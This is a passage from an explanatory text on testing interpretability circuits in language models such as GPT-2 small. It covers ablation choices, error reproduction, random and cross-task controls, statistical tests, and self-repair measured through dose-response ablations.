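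If the model avoids a name because it is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary the drink. The logit gap fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account doesn't cover.

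### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues remeasured the circuit's faithfulness while varying the details of the test. Several seemingly minor choices moved the score far from 87%.

Because the original test overwrote whole heads, the 26 heads could still exchange information through connections that the circuit doesn't include. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, the median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit produced a larger gap in favour of the right name than the full model did. The extra connections must on balance have lowered the gap, so part of the original match with the model came from connections outside the proposed circuit. This is their most troubling result, because cutting connections at specific positions is the closest test of the original claim.

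The circuit scored lower when the test ignored token positions. In that version, every head in the circuit runs normally at every position, so a duplicate token head runs throughout the sentence and not only at the second "John". Since this leaves more of the model running, the lower score suggests that these heads' outputs at other positions interfere with the answer when most other heads hold only average values.

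Replacing the averages with activations from a single three-name prompt also lowered the score, though the drop was statistically clear only when whole heads were overwritten. The remaining heads may respond to the particular names that these activations introduce.

The same reasoning probably explains why the score rose steadily with the number of reference prompts. An average over a few prompts still partly reflects their particular names. If the names vary independently, this effect shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so averaging seven prompts leaves about 38% of the variation found in a single prompt, and averaging 100 leaves 10%. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, so their averages may have pushed the circuit slightly towards irrelevant names.

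The circuit also scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary", with the repeated name first, than on those that begin "When Mary and John". Miller and colleagues don't explain why, but a single circuit may fit one order better than the other because its heads have to handle the two differently. The previous token heads act on the word after the first "John", which is "and" in one order and "went" in the other. The position signal also has to steer the name movers away from a different place in the sentence.

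The circuit a search finds can also depend on the version of the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of the task that differed in syntax, number of people or type of name, and searched for a separate circuit for each. They then tested seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small by running each circuit on the other variant's prompts. In six pairs only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in the seventh neither did. They also showed that a circuit can score well even when the prompts mix tasks that have different circuits. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model,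 but the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes.

The result even depends on whether the averaging or the percentage comes first. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps and then took a percentage. Taking the percentage on each prompt first gives a substantially higher figure, because prompts with tiny gaps inflate it. Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores on ordinary prompts also varied widely, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

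Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, and they don't single out one setting as correct. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, so it seems necessary, but it seems irrelevant if you swap in its value from another input, because the value is the same. Similarly, under zero ablation, a circuit for the indirect object task has to include the decision to output a name. Mean ablation over three-name prompts leaves that decision intact, so the circuit only has to cover how the model picks the name. On this view, the 87% score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

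### When the model picks the wrong name

All these scores depend mostly on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They ran circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts the model got right, and counted how often each circuit preferred the same name as the model.

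They tested the original 26 heads and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three searched for circuits that match the model's full output, whether or not it is correct. These are the results with mean ablation, where a normalised score of 1 means that the circuit's average gap equals the model's:

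| Circuit | Size | Normalised score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit's normalised score of 0.956 isn't directly comparable with the 87% in the first study, because the two formulas differ. Zhang and colleagues also averaged over 128 reference prompts, and using more reference prompts tends to raise the score.

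Yet when the model was wrong, this circuit usually gave the right name, which makes it a poor explanation of what the model did on those sentences. An average can easily hide this because the errors are so rare. A rule that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing a single error. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced the most errors, but still fewer than half, and it contains about a fifth of the model's connections.

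Mistakes might be harder to reproduce simply because they are close calls, where a small disturbance could tip the model either way. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers for which the model's preference was about equally strong, to within 0.1 logits. They found partners for 805 of the 884 errors:

| Circuit | Agreement on matched correct answers | Agreement on matched errors |
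|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 93.0% | 11.1% |

Close calls explain some of the difference for EAP-IG, whose agreement on correct answers fell by 17 points. They explain very little of it for the original circuit. If that circuit were only unreliable on close calls, it would have failed about as often on the matched correct answers.

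With resampled activations instead of averages, the original circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, a large increase. However, its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%, and to 71.3% on the matched correct answers. At least some of the extra agreement on errors therefore probably came from the circuit producing the wrong name more often in general.

The automatic methods may have missed the errors partly because the 13,000 prompts available for the search included only 135 errors. In a separate run of ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

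### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts by searching 3,574 possible additions to the original circuit, each an attention head at a particular position. The search rewarded additions that reproduced more of the model's errors, and penalised large extensions and any loss of more than half a percentage point of agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 additions, which more than tripled the size of the circuit.

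They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of those errors and the extended one 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Any extension brings a circuit closer to the full model, so they compared this one with random extensions of the same structure, which reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. They also tried adding a constant in favour of the repeated name, chosen to lose about as many correct answers, and this reproduced only 20%. So the gain came from the particular heads they had added, not from a larger circuit or a general bias towards the repeated name.

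The improvement carried over to resampling, where agreement on errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers also rose. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, somewhat more than the search had allowed.

The added heads reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and Zhang and colleagues traced two ways they did this. One involves the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". Some of the added heads pick up information from the word "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. Patching only this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When the added heads instead received the information for "snack", the correct name scored higher in 107 cases. Holding the S-inhibition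 heads fixed during this swap undid 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through them. The experiments don't show why "bone" misleads the model.

The other route starts at the correct name, where five heads in the first layer change how the model represents "Mary" before later heads attend to it. As a result, the name movers retrieve "Mary" less and the negative name movers retrieve it more, and both changes favour "John". Patching the altered representation into the name movers reproduced 35 of the errors, while the same patch at other words reproduced none.

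Both routes begin at words where the original circuit has no heads. Wang and colleagues looked for heads with a large average effect, and an influence that decides fewer than 1% of sentences barely changes an average. Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, acknowledged in an online discussion that the team always averaged over the full set of prompts. He called the circuit incomplete in this respect because it can't explain the full range of the model's outputs.

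### What the circuit accounts for

There is strong evidence that these heads contribute to correct answers. Changing the signals from four of them reverses the model's preference, and Shi and colleagues found the circuit more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The number of heads that is enough depends on what is being tested. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) patched heads at the last word using a sentence in which the other name repeats. In GPT-2 small, patching three heads switched the answer in more than 90% of cases. Five models with the same architecture but different random starting points needed only two, so the number can differ even between nearly identical models.

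Switching an answer requires much less than computing it, because the patched heads already carry the result of earlier computation. The 26 heads do most of that computation on a typical sentence, provided the MLP blocks keep running. We can therefore say that GPT-2 small relies on them to choose the right name in sentences of this kind, but not that they explain its choice in any particular sentence. When the model chooses the wrong name, the original circuit usually predicts the right one.

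## Controls, comparison circuits and statistics

A drop in the logit gap or in accuracy is weak evidence by itself that a model uses a circuit, because overwriting almost any part of a model does some damage. Xu tested five heads in OLMo 1B on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points, while replacing those of five random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 57.5 points. The chosen heads were concentrated in the first layer, which every later layer depends on, so much of the damage would have happened whichever heads Xu had picked from those layers.

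Researchers therefore compare the circuit's effect with the effect of disrupting something else. Each comparison tests a different rival explanation:

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random components of the same number, type and layer | Any damage of this size has the same effect |
| Another task's circuit, on the same task | The task fails without parts that many tasks need |
| The same circuit, on another task | Losing the circuit damages the model in general |
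| A donor that shares the relevant feature | The overwrite itself does the damage, or the circuit carries something else |

### Random components

The random components should match the circuit in number because removing more components usually does more damage. They should also match in type because removing an MLP block has a very different effect from removing an attention head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up up to 41% of the components in the circuits that Li and Subramani found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, but only about 4% of all components, so a control drawn from all components would consist almost entirely of heads. Xu's result shows why the layers should match too.

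Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used both a random control and a layer-matched one. The experiment tested GPT-2 small on continuing repeated lists of four words, such as "apple river chair cloud. apple river chair". Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and chose the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word. On new prompts, removing one of these heads lowered that log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five. Huang excluded the chosen heads from the layer-matched sets, since three of the five are in the first layer and could easily have been selected for their own control. Because Huang averaged the effects of single removals,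 the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five heads are removed together.

One random set of heads isn't enough as a control. When Xu removed five S-inhibition heads from OLMo 1B, accuracy on the indirect object task fell by 32 points. Removing the first random set from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the contrast "essentially infinite". Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Removing the S-inhibition heads still lowered accuracy about five times as much as removing an average random set, but the difference was much less clear-cut than it had seemed from the first set alone.

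Measuring general damage directly also helps. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that zeroing four first-layer heads cut a transformer's accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%, while zeroing four other heads in that layer left it at 85%. The model's ordinary language-modelling loss rose by similar amounts, from 1.706 to 1.823 in the first case and 1.802 in the second, so general damage can't explain why only the first set of heads mattered for the task.

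### Another task's circuit

If a circuit beats random components, it contains important parts of the model, but those parts may be important for every task. Li and Subramani tested this possibility on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

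A task's circuit was the set of components that ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. Importance was estimated with EAP-IG and again with RelP, another gradient-based discovery method. The process was then repeated with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and MLP blocks.

To measure necessity, they zeroed the circuit and compared the model's accuracy on 200 new examples with its accuracy after zeroing a random control:

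$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

If an intact model is 100% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 90% without the control and 40% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. The control's components came from outside the circuit and matched the circuit's in number and type but not in layer, so some of the measured necessity could reflect which layers the circuit's components are in. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average necessity of 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP.

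For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points that task $A$ loses when the researcher removes task $B$'s circuit. With six tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit does no more harm to it than removing another task's circuit. These are the averages, along with the median share of an individual example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

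| Unit of the circuit | Method | Specificity gap | Share of each example's circuit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, except on the indirect object task, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, the neurons that recurred across examples covered only a small part of what mattered for any single example.

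The larger circuits were unspecific mainly because they shared so many components. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. The discovery method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

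Li and Subramani also removed only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. Removing those components from the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other circuit, the removal harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Replacing the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros changed little, giving specificity gaps of 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for MLP blocks.

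Accuracy may hide some specificity, since it can't fall below zero. If ablating either of two circuits brings accuracy to zero, the two look equally damaging even if ablating one changes the logit gap much more. Still, these results seriously weaken the claim that a set of heads and MLP blocks is the addition circuit, and not just a set that addition needs. Li and Subramani point out that sharing may reflect how models work rather than a failure of the search, since a model could reuse the same general operations for many tasks.

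### The same circuit on another task

A specificity gap compares different circuits on one task. We can also keep the circuit fixed and change the task, to check whether removing the circuit does more harm on the task where it is supposed to matter. Huang measured how much the five copying heads contributed to simple addition. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so accuracy couldn't fall, but the log-probability of the right answer still could.

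Removing a copying head hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt addition, compared with a difference of 0.011 for random heads. About 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least as large as the copying heads did. Huang then committed to an analysis in advance and ran a larger version of the test with 500 examples. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The five heads still affected copying far more than random heads did, but there was no good evidence that they were specific to copying. The chosen heads did pass the specificity test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

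A fall of 0.1 nats may be large on one task and small on another, so Huang compared the difference between tasks with the same difference for random heads. A comparison task that resembles the original is a harder test than an unrelated one. Even if the copying heads had affected copying more than addition, they might still have been general heads for handling lists of words.

### A donor that shares the relevant feature

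In the last comparison, we keep the circuit and the task but change the donor. Suppose the claim is that the indirect object circuit carries information about which name occurs twice and where. We can patch the circuit from "When John and Mary went to the park, John gave a book to", which has the same names in the same order but a different place and object. If the claim is right, the logit gap should barely change. If the gap falls as far as it does with a three-name donor, then either the patch itself is harmful or the circuit also carries information about the place or the object.

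Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-inhibition heads included a partial version of this control. Patching from donor prompts with an unrelated name left most of the logit gap intact when the donors kept the position signal, and made the gap negative when they reversed it. Researchers can use a similar pair of donors to check whether a model relies on the particular reason it states. A donor that shares the relevant feature is informative only when compared with one that lacks it, because patching between two prompts with the same answer could leave the gap unchanged even if the patched components do nothing.

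*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes another control, which replaces the donor's activations with random vectors. The procedure ranks heads by how well the random patches work, then patches the top-ranked heads at the same time. This gives the control the same advantage as the real test, where researchers also choose the heads with the best scores. However, random vectors resemble the model's normal activations less than a real donor's activations do, so this control is fairly easy to beat.

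### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the full model about half the time. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's score should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
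- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should change the circuit's score more than removing one added at random.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two come from tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Another, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
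| Share of letters that are "x" (compiled) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, so the results don't show that any circuit in a full language model meets these standards. About half of the greater-than circuit's connections could be removed without making it less faithful.

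The strict tests reject a circuit only when the data show it is wrong, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit passes the equivalence or independence test. A circuit can also pass the equivalence test while being wrong on every prompt, if its scores are too high about as often as they are too low. The independence test may also be too strict. If GPT-2 small assigns some names higher probability than others, that preference could affect both scores even when the circuit alone determines the choice between them.

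Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, and the circuit passes if it probably beats at least 90% of them. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit must match the full model more closely than the random circuits do. This is harder when the random circuits are larger, because they contain more of the model. The greater-than and indirect object circuits beat random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat those with 30%.

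A circuit passes the test of partial necessity if knocking it out does more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model, and so could include parts of the circuit being tested.

In the necessity test, patching the entire model from a donor unexpectedly did less damage than patching the circuit alone on the indirect object and greater-than tasks. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A likely reason is that patching everything reproduces the donor's coherent run, while patching only the circuit leaves the other components processing a mixture of two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit.

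### Looking for the worst inputs

These tests mostly summarise behaviour over many prompts. To find the inputs on which a circuit fails, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 donors for each of three tasks. For each of the million pairs, they patched everything outside the circuit from the donor and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's:

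| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst indirect object prompts often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in these contexts. This fits the later finding by Zhang and colleagues that the object being given can affect which name the model prefers. In seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit, the same donor made the circuit predict "file", a variable that was in the donor but not in the clean prompt.

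The greater-than circuit gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. These cases combined a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a donor year ending in 01, which allows almost any answer.

Some of the divergence comes from the donors rather than from anything missing in the circuit. Unlike pairs in the original datasets, these could differ in place and object as well as in names, so the patches inserted more conflicting information. That may be why even the average divergence is so large. The search is therefore most useful for finding suspicious prompts, which researchers can then test with more closely matched donors.

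uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples a claim about rare failures needs. With 1,049 independent pairs, for example, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. For the 99.9th percentile, a similar guarantee with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 pairs. No number of random samples guarantees that the worst input is among them.

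### Checking the test on known circuits

Before trusting a surprising result, researchers should check that their code disrupts the component they intended. Huang found a mistake in existing code for removing a single head. An attention layer computes each head's output separately, then mixes the outputs with a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The code zeroed a slice of the output after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution. Its estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A simple check is to confirm that the intervention zeroes the intended head's values before mixing and leaves every other head's values unchanged.

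A compiled transformer provides a check on the whole procedure because its program determines which connections matter. A test that rejects the correct circuit, or accepts one with an essential part missing, needs fixing. Shi and colleagues used their two compiled models for this check. However, compiled models are small and tidy, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model with backup heads and shared components.

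The reverse check uses a model that shouldn't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, whose activations appeared to encode whether film reviews were positive. It recommends repeating the analysis on versions of a model with random weights, one reset block or shuffled labels. If the analysis finds an equally good circuit in these versions, the original finding is weak evidence of what the model learned.

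*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, makes results from different methods easier to compare by fixing the models, tasks, donor prompts and measures. It has separate data for developing a method and for testing it, and one test set is private so that researchers can't tune their methods to it. The benchmark includes random circuits for comparison and a model trained to solve the indirect object task with a known circuit. On that model, a method's score is the probability that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

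For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, *MIB* measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which is higher for circuits that preserve performance with few connections. The other is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. A circuit that outperforms the model because it lacks negative heads can do better on the first score but does worse on the second.

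A second part of the benchmark tests claims about what an activation represents, using donors that change or keep a particular variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on *MIB*, combining several discovery methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well for finding circuits.

### Variation between prompts

A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. With a fast gradient-based estimate of the effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

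A confidence interval shows how precisely the researcher has measured the average effect. If the standard deviation is half the average effect, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average. More prompts would reduce the standard error, but they wouldn't make the effect vary less between prompts. Reports should therefore give both the spread across prompts and the confidence interval.

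Researchers often compute the interval with the bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They do this thousands of times, calculate the average for each new set, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of those averages. The effect for Huang's five heads was 0.412 nats, with a bootstrap interval from 0.353 to 0.474.

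The calculation should count independent prompts, not runs. The million pairs in the adversarial evaluation came from only 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 donors, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively treated them as 1,000 independent samples. A test of 1,000 sentences from one template can give a narrow interval for that template but almost no information about others.

### Separate data and a fixed analysis

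Researchers who choose the heads with the largest effects will tend to choose some whose effects were large on those prompts by chance. If they measure the heads again on the same prompts, they count those chance effects as evidence. Huang avoided this by choosing heads on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. The ranking of heads was very stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the halves, but Huang tried only one split.

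Whole circuits are often less stable. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a new circuit each time. Two of these circuits shared, on average across three models and three tasks, 56% of their combined connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure exceeds 80%. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the prompts used to find it.

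Testing many components also produces false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered and we tested each at the usual 5% level, we would expect about seven to look significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. If we compare a circuit with $B$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so Huang's value of 0.001 from 1,000 sets means only that no random set did as well.

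Researchers also make many other choices that could favour a result, such as the rival answer, the donors, the measure and the control task. They can reduce this problem by writing down the analysis before looking at the test data. In Huang's second specificity test, for example, a researcher free to try other control tasks after the first result might have found one that gave a p-value below 0.05. Researchers can explore without these restrictions if they confirm their findings on new data.

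### Stopping a test early

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If researchers check the result every 100 prompts and stop when it looks good, they have many chances to be misled, so the true error rate is above 5%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often researchers check and whenever they stop.

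For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval for $n$ prompts extends either side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error, such as 0.05. To allow for repeated checking, we can divide that chance among all possible stopping points by replacing $\delta$ with

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These smaller chances add up to $\delta$ over every possible $n$, but they make the interval wider. At 2,000 prompts, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

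Asiaee gets much narrower intervals with a method based on betting. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler reaches 20. It rules out wrong values quickly when scores vary little. In tests on indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small, the margin at 2,000 prompts was about 0.005.

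Asiaee restored a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run and measured how much of the clean logit gap returned. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the gap on average. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true average was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. The same approach works for the difference between two circuits' scores on the same prompts, which usually varies less than either score alone. Researchers can also sample suspected failures more often if they give those cases less weight in the average.

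The method requires scores with fixed limits, so Asiaee counted any recovery above 100% as 100% and any below zero as zero. This can hide cases where a circuit overshoots. The intervals also don't help much in choosing between circuits. Three name mover heads alone recovered 96.4%, less than one percentage point below the 13-head circuit. Both passed the 95% threshold, and other circuits might too.

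## How the test misses real use and reports false use

A precise measurement can still be misleading. Overwriting a component changes the input to every later component, and these may compensate, hiding the fact that the model was using the one overwritten. A patch can also change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use, and a circuit that passes a test may be one of many that would pass.

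### Compensation

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensate for the loss of the main ones. Whole layers can also compensate for each other. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Researchers usually call either kind of compensation self-repair.

Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit gap of 3.5, and a later component replaces 70% of that contribution when we ablate the head. The gap falls by only 0.6, to 2.9, so the head seems less than a third as important as it is. One sign of this problem is a direct contribution from the head that is much larger than the fall in the gap.

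Two different mechanisms could produce these numbers. The later component could be a backup, which adds nothing in the clean run and switches on when the head's signal is nearly gone. Or it could be a counterweight, which always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds. It then subtracts 1.4 in the clean run and nothing after the ablation. Other interventions can distinguish the two:

| What we remove | Gap with a backup | Gap with a counterweight |
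|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half of the head's signal | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| The head | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| The later component | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Both | 1.5 | 2.9 |

If the later component is already disabled, removing the head lowers the logit gap by 2, whether that component is a counterweight or a backup. But the original drop of 0.6 has a different explanation in each case. With a counterweight, 0.6 is the head's true net effect in the clean run, because the head adds 2 but also causes the later component to subtract 1.4. With a backup, the head contributes the full 2 in the clean run, and the later component adds 1.4 only when the head is removed.

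### Every replacement is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation comes from connections already active in the clean run. They varied the amount of signal because an ordinary ablation compares only two points, with and without the component, and so can't show this.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons. Swapping the core's activations between partners removed 53% to 57% of the gap between the right and wrong verdicts.

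Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the clean activation, 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, and −1 is the partner's activation. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$:

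| Replacement for the true statement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Mean over a dataset | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Donor that is another true statement | 5.5 | 0.75 |
| Donor that is another false statement | 2.5 | −0.75 |

Here zero ablation inserts a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces, rather than removing the neuron's signal. On the false partner, zero ablation gives a dose of 2, so it strengthens the signal already there.

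The mean is close to neutral on average if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from neutral for a single pair. If a neuron's activations on a pair are 4.2 and 3.8, a mean of 4.5 gives the first statement a dose of 2.5. Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. On the indirect object task, mean ablation gave one name mover a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs, and gave another such a dose on 40%.

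With random donors from a balanced set, the dose tends to fall near 1, which barely changes the signal, or near −1, which nearly reverses it. Each happens in about half the runs, and averaging over donors would hide the difference.

### The linear law

To see how later components respond, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and then measured what each component contributed to the gap. They did this by replacing the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had a matching dose, and recording how far the gap fell. For component $r$, the contribution was roughly a straight line:

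$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term is what the component contributes when the core is neutral. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much the core's signal changes that contribution. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B, the fitted line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the clean run, −0.39 with the core set to neutral and about 0 with the core reversed. Setting the core to neutral only shrinks the neuron's usual negative contribution, but the change of 0.4 would seem to be compensation.

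They tested 81 components, mostly neurons, that came after the core and had output weights related to words for truth or falsity. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Because of how they chose the components, the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

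The law is only approximate. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at ½ and −½, depending on the model, but a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error at the new doses. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off. So "68 of 81 follow the law" means that most of these components respond smoothly and roughly in proportion to the core's signal.

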